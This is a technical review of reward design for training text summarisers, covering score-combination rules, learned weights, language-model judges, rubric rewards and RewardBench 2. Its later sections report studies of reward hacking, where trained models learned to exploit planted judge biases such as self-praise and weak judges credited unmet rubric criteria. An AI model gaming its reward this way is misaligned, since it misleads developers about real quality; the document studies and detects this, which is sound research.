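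In reinforcement learning, the rule for combining scores also determines what the summariser improves. For summary P, the mean gives the same reward for raising any of the three scores by 0.05. The minimum rewards only better coverage. The product rewards better coverage more than twice as much as better faithfulness for the same increase.

### Improving the weakest quality

In *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) trained small summarisers on news articles and US congressional bills. They scored the summaries with UniEval, a question-answering model that rates coherence, consistency (faithfulness), fluency and relevance (similar to coverage). In one of their methods, the reward is whichever of the four scores is currently lowest, minus the usual KL penalty.

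Their other method never combines the scores. For each quality, it calculates a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that score. Two gradients g_p and g_q conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step along one then lowers the other score. The method removes the conflicting part by projection:

g_p ← g_p − (g_p · g_q / ‖g_q‖²) · g_q

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and its gradient is (1, 0) for faithfulness and (−2, 1) for coverage. Adding the two gradients gives (−1, 1), a step that improves coverage but makes the summaries less faithful. Projection removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with the other, leaving (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1). Their sum, (0.2, 1.4), improves both qualities.

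The table shows UniEval's scores on the bills for BART-large, a summariser with about 400 million parameters.

| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.884 | 0.865 | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.864 |
| Reward is the sum of the scores | 0.922 | 0.931 | 0.465 | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| Sum of four separate losses | 0.892 | 0.887 | 0.872 | 0.861 | 0.878 |
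| Reward is the lowest score | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.869 | 0.886 |
| Projected gradients | 0.900 | 0.895 | 0.877 | 0.871 | 0.886 |

When the reward was the sum of the four scores, fluency collapsed. Ryu and colleagues conclude that summing widens the gap between strong and weak qualities. That can't be the whole explanation, because the average score fell from 0.864 to 0.809 even though training was meant to raise the sum. The training was probably unstable. If the researchers left β (the weight on the KL penalty) unchanged, summing four scores also made the penalty about four times weaker relative to the reward.

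These results come from UniEval, which also supplied the reward, so the human test is more informative. Three experts with experience of government documents rated summaries of ten bills. The average rating for faithfulness rose from 3.81 with imitation alone to 4.17 with the lowest-score reward and 4.42 with projection. Conciseness rose from 3.76 to about 4.75 with both methods, which cut the summaries to roughly half their original length. On news, the shorter summaries may have lost information, as their QuestEval score fell from 0.594 to about 0.555. QuestEval generates questions from the source and the summary and checks whether each text answers the questions generated from the other.

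Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*, consider projection too expensive for large language models and use a product instead. They train with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several summaries of a source, here eight, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Apart from a cap on very high values, their reward with equal weights is:

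reward = product over the qualities of (score − lowest score in the group + 0.1)

If P, Q and R were the whole group, their rewards would be 0.0165, 0.0120 and 0.0163. P would rank first by a small margin, and Q would rank last because it is the least concise, even though the method is meant to favour balanced summaries. Adding a poor fourth summary with scores of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 would put R ahead of P. The ranking of two summaries therefore depends on which other summaries the model wrote.

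In the researchers' experiment on bills, training a 7-billion-parameter model on an equally weighted sum of the scores raised the average UniEval score from 0.892 to 0.912, but consistency fell from 0.843 to 0.823. Training on the product instead raised the average to 0.928 and consistency to 0.853. The researchers again used UniEval both as the reward and to measure the results, and this time they did no human evaluation.

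Adding scores causes a further problem in GRPO, which divides each summary's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. For example, a summary might earn one point for being faithful and one for being short enough. In a group of two, totals of 0 and 1 become −1 and 1 after this rescaling, and so do totals of 0 and 2. Meeting both demands then counts no more than meeting one. *GDPO* (2026) rescales the rewards separately before adding them, which preserves the difference.

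### Learning the weights from people

A developer can also fit the rule to raters' choices. Nath, Siledar and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Domain Knowledge for Efficient Reward Modeling in RLHF*, did this for summaries of product reviews. With experts from an e-commerce company, they settled on seven features:

- coverage of the aspects of the product that reviewers discuss
- coverage of the reviewers' opinions
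- faithfulness to those opinions
- conciseness
- relevance
- absence of invented content
- correct language

A general language model scores a summary on each of seven features, and a small neural network combines the scores into one reward. Only the small network learns from people's comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry model. It needed 940 comparisons, less than a twentieth of the number in the smallest public preference dataset the researchers knew of.

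Because the input features have clear meanings, the researchers could check what the network had learned. They raised and lowered each feature by 0.1, kept the others fixed and measured the change in reward. Invented content affected the reward most, which matches the raters' explanation of why they rejected summaries.

Nath and colleagues also trained a summariser on the plain mean of the seven features. Its summaries scored 3.09 for absence of invented content, against 4.07 for the summariser trained on the fitted rule. The two differed by at most 0.04 on coverage of aspects, faithfulness to opinions and relevance. The same model scored the features in both training and evaluation, so the summariser may have learned to exploit its mistakes. But three experts who ranked anonymous summaries also preferred those from the summariser trained on the fitted rule. The result suggests that equal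 weights can be a poor choice when people care much more about one quality than the others. The fitted rule still pools the judgements of raters with different priorities, as an ordinary reward model does.

Weights can also differ from reader to reader. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, start with a set of specialised models, each trained to maximise one score. They had 29 for summarising radiology reports. To find out which scores matter to a particular user, they fit this formula to the user's choices between summaries:

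P(A preferred to B) = σ(w · d / τ)

The vector d lists the differences between A's and B's scores, rescaled so that the largest has size 1. The user's weights w sum to 1, and a smaller τ means the user follows them more consistently. The method then averages the specialised models' parameters, weighted by w, so a new user doesn't need a newly trained model.

The radiology test used six simulated users, played by a language model that was given a description of each. After 100 choices per user, they preferred the personalised summaries to those from an equal mix of all 29 models in 91.7% of comparisons that had a clear winner. The equal mix may be a weak baseline, because the win rate was only 76.8% against the original model, before any specialised training. A simpler way of estimating the weights, which makes no prior assumption about them, beat the main method about 72% of the time. The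 experiment therefore shows that 100 choices can be enough to estimate useful weights, but not that the main method is the best way to do so or that real doctors would notice the benefit.

The formula also assumes a weighted sum, so it can't represent a reader who usually prefers Q to both P and R.

### How finely to score each quality

Splitting a score into three helps only if the three scores contain more information than the original one. Song, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*, tested this with a dataset, FeedSum. Detailed human judgements are expensive (an earlier project spent more than $30,000 on 2,025 summaries), so they had language models rate the summaries. They used 13 models, from older ones such as BART to GPT-4-turbo, to summarise 14,000 documents from seven domains, including news, medical papers, interviews and meetings. After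 removing failures, they had feedback on 125,000 document-summary pairs.

The researchers collected four kinds of feedback on these summaries. The most detailed kind gives three percentages:

- Faithfulness is the share of the summary's sentences that the source supports.
- Coverage is the share of the source's key facts that appear in the summary. A key fact is a short sentence with one important piece of information.
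- Conciseness is the share of the summary's sentences that contain a key fact.

When there were three scores, the researchers averaged them with equal weight. For each kind of feedback, they built 92,000 pairs in which one summary had a high score and the other a clearly lower one, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on those pairs with DPO. The table shows people's ratings of the results as the same three percentages.

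| Feedback used in training | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 63.6% | 78.4% | 77.4% |
| One score from 1 to 5, small rater model | 86.8% | 66.9% | 82.6% | 78.7% |
| One score from 1 to 5, large rater model | 94.7% | 67.5% | 84.0% | 82.0% |
| Three scores from 1 to 5, large rater model | 92.5% | 66.4% | 86.9% | 81.9% |
| Three percentages, large rater model | 98.0% | 69.7% | 95.9% | 87.9% |

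A better rater model helped, but replacing its single score with three scores from 1 to 5 did not, even though the mean of the three correlated better with human judgements of individual summaries (0.589, against 0.470 for the single score). This is probably because the rater model gave nearly every summary by a modern language model at least 4 out of 5. As a result, 81% of the rejected summaries in the training pairs came from the three oldest summarisers, and the model trained on those pairs mostly learned to avoid writing like those summarisers. When the scores were percentages instead, the figure was 31%, so many more pairs compared summaries by modern models.

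The evaluation somewhat favours the percentage feedback, because people measured exactly the qualities it rewards. The conciseness measure also penalises long sentences too little, because a sentence with one key fact and a lot of padding counts as fully concise.

Song, Yun and colleagues then trained separate summarisers, each on a single percentage. A language model scored the results, so these figures aren't comparable with those in the previous table.

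| Trained to improve | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 86.4% | 58.3% | 45.0% |
| Faithfulness | 94.2% | 57.7% | 68.6% |
| Coverage | 84.6% | 64.0% | 43.8% |
| Conciseness | 87.7% | 49.3% | 89.2% |
| Mean of all three | 93.1% | 61.4% | 65.9% |

Coverage and conciseness conflict. Training on conciseness alone lowered coverage by nine points, and training on coverage alone slightly lowered both conciseness and faithfulness. Training on the mean of the three scores achieved most of the possible gain in faithfulness, but only about half of the possible gain in each of coverage and conciseness.

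An average can also hide a large trade-off. The researchers repeated the training with KTO, a method that learns from summaries labelled individually as good or bad instead of from pairs. Its mean score was 73.0%, almost the same as DPO's 73.5%, but its summaries contained far more unsupported statements. Its faithfulness was only 80.9%, lower than before training, while its conciseness had risen to 78.8%.

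### Combining several measures of faithfulness

Even faithfulness may need more than one score, because automatic measures of it are sometimes wrong. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) combined two measures that take little compute. One measures how similar in meaning the summary's sentences are to the source. The other uses a model trained to detect whether one text follows from another.

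One method has the summariser write two nearly identical summaries of the same source, so that differences in style don't affect the result. Two measures then each pick the more faithful summary. The method adds the pair to the DPO training data if the measures agree and discards it otherwise. The measures score on different scales, but this doesn't matter because the method uses only their choices.

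The measures disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs, depending on the summariser and dataset. If their errors were independent, disagreement on 30% of pairs would mean that each measure was right about 82% of the time, and that they were right about 95% of the time when they agreed. But both measures may miss the same errors, so the benefit of agreement is probably smaller.

The researchers checked the results with AlignScore, a faithfulness measure they had not used in training. BART's score on one-sentence news summaries rose from 61.9 to 86.6. Newer models started higher and gained less. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 91.4 on Reddit posts before training. Training on one measure alone gave 92.1 or 90.8, depending on the measure. Using both gave 91.8, and discarding cases where the two measures disagreed raised this to 93.5. But in the same test with GPT-J, an older 6-billion-parameter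 model, discarding these cases lowered the score from 95.6 to 93.7.

The new models' summaries were more faithful, but when GPT-4o mini compared summaries of Reddit posts for overall quality, it preferred them to those of models trained on human preferences only 39% to 43% of the time. Its explanations suggest that it tended to choose summaries with more detail, while the new models left details out to avoid mistakes. Ye and colleagues call some of this detail unnecessary, but a reader who wanted it would find the new summaries less complete.

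Training on human preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models tested, by 1.2 to 11.8 points. In 2020, by contrast, raters found summaries from feedback-trained models more accurate than those from models trained by imitation. The newer result suggests that training on overall preferences can't be relied on to improve faithfulness, but it doesn't overturn the older one, because the two studies used different models and measured faithfulness differently.

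Requiring agreement works here because both measures are meant to detect the same quality, so a disagreement usually means that one of them is wrong. Faithfulness and coverage are different qualities, so their scores can favour different summaries and both be right. Each of the summaries P, Q and R beats each of the others on at least one quality, so a rule that kept only the pairs where every score favoured the same summary would discard all three pairs and leave no data about the trade-off.

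### Testing whether a summary does its job

The scores discussed so far rate the text of a summary. A reward can also depend on what someone, or another program, can do with it. *SUMONE*, which condenses the older part of an AI agent's record of past steps, works this way. During training, the method hides about half of that older part, in blocks of roughly 512 tokens. A second model, which stays fixed, tries to reconstruct the hidden blocks from the summary and the parts it can still see. A judge compares each attempt with the original, and the summary S receives this reward:

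R(S) = Q(S) − λ · |S| / L_max

Q(S) is recall plus precision, averaged over the hidden blocks. Recall is the share of a block's content that the reconstruction recovers, and precision is the share of the reconstruction that the original supports. |S| is the length of the summary, L_max is the maximum length, and λ sets the weight of the length penalty.

The researchers got the best results with λ, the weight on the length penalty, set to 0.1. If recall is 0.6, precision is 0.8 and the summary uses half the allowed length, the reward is 1.4 − 0.05 = 1.35. Using the full length would lower the reward by another 0.05, so a longer summary would score higher only if recall and precision together rose by more than that. The reward is still a weighted sum with weights the researchers chose.

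Scoring each quality separately and combining the scores did better than asking a judge to rate the summary directly. The table compares a 2-billion-parameter summariser trained with each reward against the same summariser before training, and against agents that kept the full record.

| Memory | Web research | Software repair | Questions about past conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
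| Untrained summariser | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Trained on a judge's rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Trained on reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |

On the first two tasks, the summaries preserved most of the agents' performance and cut the total cost by about three quarters. Performance fell far more on questions about past conversations, perhaps because the training data contained only web searches and software engineering.

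The reward has no term for readability. The researchers' prompt asks for a brief that makes sense without the conversation, but cryptic shorthand would get the same reward if the second model could interpret it. The reward also weights every hidden block equally, so a page of routine output counts as much as the user's main instruction. It checks faithfulness only indirectly, because precision measures errors in the reconstruction. An invented claim in the summary therefore lowers the reward only if it leads the second model to write something wrong. These gaps matter less for an agent's memory than for a summary people read and trust.

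The main reward in *MaxIM* is for usefulness. A running summary scores higher when it makes information needed later, such as the answer to a question about a paper, easier to predict. *MaxIM* argues that with this reward alone, a summariser could score well by making up plausible text that happens to match the target. It therefore adds a separate reward for faithfulness, which favours summaries closely tied to the previous summary and the newest material.

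### When the scores are noisy or overlap

With all of these methods, the separate scores may be no more reliable than a single score, and they may largely measure the same thing. There is good evidence for both objections.

*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared two language models' scores for SummEval news summaries with expert ratings. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, consistency and relevance. For fluency it was worse than chance, at −0.42 with one judge and −0.11 with the other. The instructions may partly explain this, because they penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. But crowd workers also did badly on fluency, at −0.39. *SLMJury* (2026) tested smaller judges on the same dataset, and the best judge's correlation with human ratings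 ranged from 0.62 for coherence to 0.42 for fluency.

Noise in the scores affects some combination rules more than others. Suppose Q's true score is 0.70 on every quality, and the measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean of the three scores is still 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The minimum has a standard deviation of about 0.075 and averages only about 0.62, because it is always the lowest of the three noisy scores. R's minimum stays close to 0.50, since one of its scores is far below the others. Noise therefore reduces Q's average advantage over R under the minimum rule from 0.20 to about 0.12.

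Overlap between criteria changes their effective weights without the developer noticing. In *Deterministic vs. Probabilistic Summarisation* (2026), a language model ranked summaries of computer code on five criteria. Rankings on four of them, including accuracy and adequacy, had correlations of 0.88 to 0.92 with the overall ranking, but the correlation for conciseness was only 0.40. Some correlation is inevitable because the overall ranking combines the criteria. If those four mostly measure the same general impression, giving all five equal weight counts that impression about four times and conciseness once.

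People can also fail to separate the criteria. Haldar and colleagues note that SummEval's crowd workers rated the four qualities almost interchangeably, while its experts distinguished them. The judge models' internal features seem to match the experts' ratings better than their scores do. The researchers found that different features were linked to different qualities. When they trained simple classifiers on a few dozen of these features to predict expert ratings, agreement on fluency rose from −0.42 to 0.56 for one judge. Agreement improved in seven of the eight combinations of judge and quality, but fell from 0.64 to 0.56 for one judge's consistency score. The training and test data could include summaries of the same articles, which may have inflated the classifiers' results.

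The FeedSum experiments are the most direct test of whether separate scores are useful. Training on conciseness alone sharply reduced coverage, so the three percentages do not all measure the same thing. But training on three scores, each on a coarse scale, produced no better a summariser than training on one. Separate scores helped only when the rater model checked individual sentences and facts, which gave each score its own evidence.

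## Language models as judges of summaries

A language model needs only a prompt with written instructions to judge summaries. Human raters have to read every source, and a trained reward model needs thousands of their choices before it can score anything. The language model can replace the raters by making the comparisons that a reward model learns from. It can also replace the reward model by scoring summaries directly while the summariser trains.

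### From rating instructions to a prompt

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, print the prompt they gave their judges for Reddit summaries. It begins by defining coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, almost word for word as OpenAI defined them for its raters in 2020. Good coverage still includes matching the purpose of the post, such as asking for advice. The prompt then tells the model that it is an expert summary rater and asks for a score from 1 (awful) to 10 (perfect). The post and the summary follow, and the prompt ends with "SCORE:". A program extracts the number from the model's reply and uses it as the reward.

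The 2026 prompt therefore keeps the 2020 definitions but leaves out the descriptions of particular scores, and the judge does not get the training or regular corrections that the researchers gave the 2020 raters. The judge must give one number and decide for itself how to weigh the defined qualities.

The definitions may also have less influence than their prominence suggests. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared a prompt that only asked which summary was better with one that resembled full rating instructions. The longer prompt raised the judge's agreement with raters only from 76.1% to 77.4%. Gehrmann cites two other studies in which the detail of a judge's prompt made little difference. If this is generally true, judges mostly apply criteria they learned in training.

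A judge can also read two summaries together and choose the better one. He and colleagues tried both methods on about 1,000 human comparisons from the 2020 data. When judges gave scores, the summary with the higher score counted as their choice.

| Judge | Agreement with raters, using scores | Agreement with raters, choosing directly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.3% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 | 76.1% | 72.9% |
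| Qwen2 72B | 75.0% | 71.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 58.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.2% | 61.0% |

Part of the gap probably comes from position bias, a tendency to favour whichever summary comes first (or second). The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the agreement, so a judge that always chose the first summary would get 50%. Llama 3 70B got 58.1%, which looks like strong position bias. Scoring one summary at a time avoids the problem, but two summaries often get the same whole-number score. These tied pairs tend to be the difficult ones, so any test that leaves them out makes individual scoring look better than it is.

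### AI feedback on TL;DR

Lee and colleagues at Google made the first direct comparison of human and AI feedback on the TL;DR posts. Their judge was PaLM 2 Large, a model now several generations old. It received instructions, a post and two summaries. In the best version, it first wrote an explanation of which summary was better. The researchers then took its probabilities for "1" and "2" as the next token and rescaled them to sum to 1. They repeated this with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results, which cancels much of the position bias.

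The judge's probabilities contain more information than a rater's single vote. If the judge gives summary A a 60% chance of being better than summary B, the reward model's loss is lowest when A scores about 0.41 points (log(0.6/0.4)) more than B.

The judge, the largest version of PaLM 2 that Lee and colleagues tested, agreed with raters on 78.0% of comparisons. They compared this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in 2020, but that makes the judge look better than it should, because they tested it only on comparisons where the rater had been confident. It is fairer to compare the judge with Munos and colleagues' models, which were 76% to 78% accurate on confident comparisons. The judge matched them without being trained on the raters' choices. Smaller versions of PaLM 2 agreed with raters 73.8% and 62.7% of the time. Worked examples did not help, and eight of them lowered the judge's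 agreement to 69.8%.

The researchers next trained one reward model on the judge's labels and another on the original human labels, then trained a summariser against each. Human evaluators ranked the summaries.

| Summariser | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on AI labels | Imitation only | 71% |
| Trained on human labels | Imitation only | 73% |
| Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels | 50% |
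| Trained on the smallest judge's labels | Imitation only | 68% |
| Trained on the smallest judge's direct scores | Imitation only | 74% |
| Trained on the smallest judge's direct scores | Trained on the smallest judge's labels | 60% |

The smallest judge agreed with raters on only 62.7% of comparisons, yet its labels still produced a much better summariser. This may be because a reward model can average out many random mistakes.

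In the last two rows, the judge scored each new summary during training, and there was no separate reward model. The score is the average of the numbers from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the judge gives to each:

score = 1 · P(1) + 2 · P(2) + … + 10 · P(10)

If a judge gives 7 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.3 and 6 a probability of 0.2, the score is the weighted average, 7.1. This average distinguishes summaries that would both get a 7 if the judge had to pick one number. Lee and colleagues suggest another reason for the improvement, which is that a reward model trained on the starting summariser's output becomes outdated as the summariser changes, while a general judge does not depend on that output.

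They estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. Adding AI labels to human labels gave no improvement over human labels alone. In the summaries, they found cases where the summariser trained on human labels invented a plausible detail, such as the poster's age, and the one trained on AI labels did not. The summariser trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or added "How do I get over this?" to summaries of posts that had not asked. But in a blind test on 70 examples, people's rankings for accuracy, coverage and coherence showed no significant difference between the two.

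Later experiments on the same posts often have no human evaluators. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used their own method to train a 7-billion-parameter model on a judge's scores, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the result to the starting model 98.3% of the time. Its summaries averaged 250 characters. The only other method above 90% averaged 409 characters, and the rest averaged between 146 and 207. GPT-4 also favoured longer summaries in the InstruSum experiments, so length may explain some of this success. In the group's 2026 paper, with newer models throughout and GPT-5.1 as the evaluator, the same method won 80.1% of comparisons and PPO won 60.7%. These results show that training on one language model's scores can produce summaries that another prefers, but not whether human readers would prefer them too.

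### Rubrics as rewards

A judge's overall score gives no reasons. In rubric-based reinforcement learning, the judge instead answers a list of yes-or-no questions written for the particular request, and a formula turns the answers into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), at Scale AI, set out the usual formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the response should do and negative for something it should avoid:

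reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / (sum of all weights)

The formula ignores the minus signs on weights. Suppose a rubric for the Ford timeline gives 3 points for stating when the plant opened, 2 for the planned production figure and −3 for any date the article does not support. GPT-4's timeline meets the first two criteria but includes an invented year, so its reward is 5/8, or 0.625. If whoever wrote the rubric had not thought to penalise invented dates, the same timeline would have earned 5/5.

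Such a reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out, and Mahmoud and colleagues studied both. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the training, marked the same answers against the same rubrics.

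To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers counted how many of the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit were rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The weak judge's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off.

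Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the response had only implied or left out. In 29%, it accepted a related point or a general match of topic. All three could easily happen with a summary. For example, a judge would often mark the criterion "says that the plant will cut production and why" as met when the summary mentions only the cut.

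The researchers could also detect the problem without the panel. They had the trained model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it found those answers without the rubric. If training is working, the model should learn to write that way without the rubric, and the gap should shrink. The gap followed the panel's scores closely in all four runs (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, near the point where the panel's scores peaked.

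Using a stronger judge did not make up for an incomplete rubric. After training with the strong judge on medical questions, a panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers 85.8% of the time when it judged with the rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers 78.4% of the time when it judged without them. On seven-point scales, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

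The balance of the rubrics probably explains much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can easily list the facts a response should include, but can't list every way it might go wrong. The evidence is only a correlation, since the researchers did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics. They also ran each setting only once.

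Invented claims are easier to cover with one general criterion in summaries than in medical answers, because everything a faithful summary says should have support in the source. A judge can check this claim by claim. The criterion still needs enough weight that a long list of facts to include doesn't outweigh it, and conciseness needs a separate criterion.

### Planting a bias to study rubric hacking

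In ordinary training, researchers can't tell how much of a rising score is real improvement. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from a simple model of the judge's score:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

The judge's bias depends on features of the summary that raise its score without making it better. Reward hacking occurs when the average bias rises while true quality stays level or falls. Random noise matters less because a summariser cannot learn to produce it.

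Since nobody can observe true quality, the researchers planted a bias of known size. One judge scored each response against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if it found a chosen feature. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a fixed format. The difference between the scores with and without the bonus is the part of the reward that comes from the planted bias. The first judge is also biased, so its score is only a stand-in for true quality.

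The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with each feature on two datasets: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains medical conversations. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They determined when it began from how the gap grew and how the feature spread among high-scoring responses. An odds ratio above 1 in the table means that, early in training, the feature was more common in good responses than in poor ones.

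| Rewarded feature | Dataset | Odds ratio | Training step when hacking began | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Fixed format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

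On each dataset, the model exploited a feature sooner if that feature already tended to accompany good responses. Each dataset had only three runs, but this association plausibly explains the earlier exploitation, because training that rewards good responses also makes their incidental features more common. A closing request for advice would be one such feature in summaries of relationship posts.

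Hacking also reduced performance. On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted bias, and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

The last column of the table comes from a detection agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing training logs. It had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early responses with late ones to identify a likely shortcut, then counted how often it occurred and narrowed down when it began. Simpler monitors that examined each training step separately missed three of the six cases, probably because a self-congratulating response looks harmless until such responses become the norm. Detection is likely to be harder in practice, because real judges have many overlapping biases and Wang and colleagues planted only one at a time.

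### Judges against trained scorers

A developer can check whether a summary is faithful by prompting a language model to judge it or by training a model for that one question. Gehrmann compared the two on SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages. He used 7,793 test summaries of news articles, each with a yes-or-no label for whether the article supports it. The prompted judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, received the same instructions as the human raters.

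The trained model correlated better with the human labels (0.59) than the judges did (0.42 to 0.50). The judges' answers matched the labels for 70% to 74% of the summaries.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed with each other on 89% of summaries, while human raters agreed with each other on only 73%. If every summary has a right answer, raters who agree 73% of the time are each right roughly 84% of the time, and a judge that matches their labels 74% of the time is right roughly 85% of the time. Two such judges with independent errors would agree on only about 75% of summaries. The 89% agreement therefore suggests that the two models mostly differ from the human labels on the same summaries, so using one to check the other would catch few of those cases.

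It is less clear which side is wrong on those summaries. Gehrmann suggests that quirks in the labels may have put the judges at a disadvantage, since a model trained on SEAHORSE can learn its raters' habits while a prompted model cannot. *Averaging Bias* (2026) argues that people's labels in faithfulness benchmarks generally do not reliably reflect whether each sentence has support.

Gehrmann cites 2025 work by a different Huang and colleagues in which judges outperformed specialised models in similar tests. He also cites a study by Bavaresco and colleagues, which found that judges' ratings of summaries correlated only weakly with people's. He concludes that it remains unclear whether judges have caught up with specialised models. The judges did better than a general model trained to detect whether one text follows from another, so they are still useful where there are no labels to train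 on.

Tests of newer judges use different data, so they do not settle the comparison, but they show large differences between models. In *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026), two judges checked 1,000 summaries by a small model for invented content. GPT-5.2 found none, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found it in 25.5%. Five people then examined 100 summaries on which the judges disagreed. They agreed with Claude in 84% of cases and with GPT-5.2 in 38%, so they must sometimes have accepted both verdicts. GPT-5.2 gave every summary the same verdict, which would have been useless here as a reward for faithfulness.

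A language model judge in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025) also scored summaries higher than people did. It gave five summarisation systems average faithfulness scores between 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5, while people's averages ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. It also scored the system that people rated least faithful slightly above GPT-5, which people rated highest.

More recent models can do better. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tested how well models rate the faithfulness of generated texts to their input. On 108 texts not used to develop the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol gave exactly the same rating as people about 70% of the time. Its weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.74. DeepSeek's fell from 0.555 on the texts used to refine the prompt to 0.350 on the new ones, even though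 the researchers had refined the prompt with DeepSeek. A developer who tests a judge on the same examples used to write its prompt could easily overestimate how well it agrees with people.

Small error rates also add up over a whole summary. In *Averaging Bias*, Qwen3-32B disagreed with a human annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark. If each disagreement were an independent error by the model, it would judge every sentence correctly in only 46% to 59% of five-sentence summaries.

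*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) offers less support for the common worry that judges favour text written by language models. The same models acted as summarisers and judges, and every judge rated human-written summaries higher for informativeness and faithfulness, as people did.

Judges have more trouble when all the summaries are good. In *MDSEval* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), people rated five summaries of each of 198 conversations that included a shared image. For coherence and conciseness, the scores of several older judges correlated with people's ratings at between about −0.07 and 0.09. The correlations may be low partly because most of the ratings were close together, which tends to weaken a correlation. But a summariser late in training also produces summaries that are all good, and the reward model has to rank them.

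### What RewardBench 2 measures

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench. For most of its 1,865 prompts, the reward model scores four responses and succeeds only if it gives the one correct response the highest score. Random guessing would succeed on 25% of these prompts. A reward model with an independent 87% chance of scoring the correct response above each wrong one would succeed on about 66% of them.

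| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | An answer that stays on topic |
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors |
| Safety | 450 | A suitable decision to help or refuse |
| Mathematics | 183 | A correct solution |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several equally correct answers |

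None of the benchmark's six domains is summarisation. Most prompts come from real conversations with chatbots, so some may ask for a summary, but these are not scored separately. The factuality questions test whether an answer is true, not whether a given source supports it. The precise instructions are closer to requests for a certain length or format, and they were the hardest domain for most of the leading models. The best reward model overall, a trained model with 8 billion parameters, succeeded on 66.3% of them.

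That model averaged 84.1% across the domains, compared with 79.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted as a judge. The judge was much better at mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%), but the trained model was better at factuality (84.6% against 75.5%) and focus (98.4% against 80.5%). Judges have improved greatly since 2025, so the ranking may no longer hold.

Malik and colleagues checked whether the benchmark predicts results by using 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87, but none of these tests involved summaries either.

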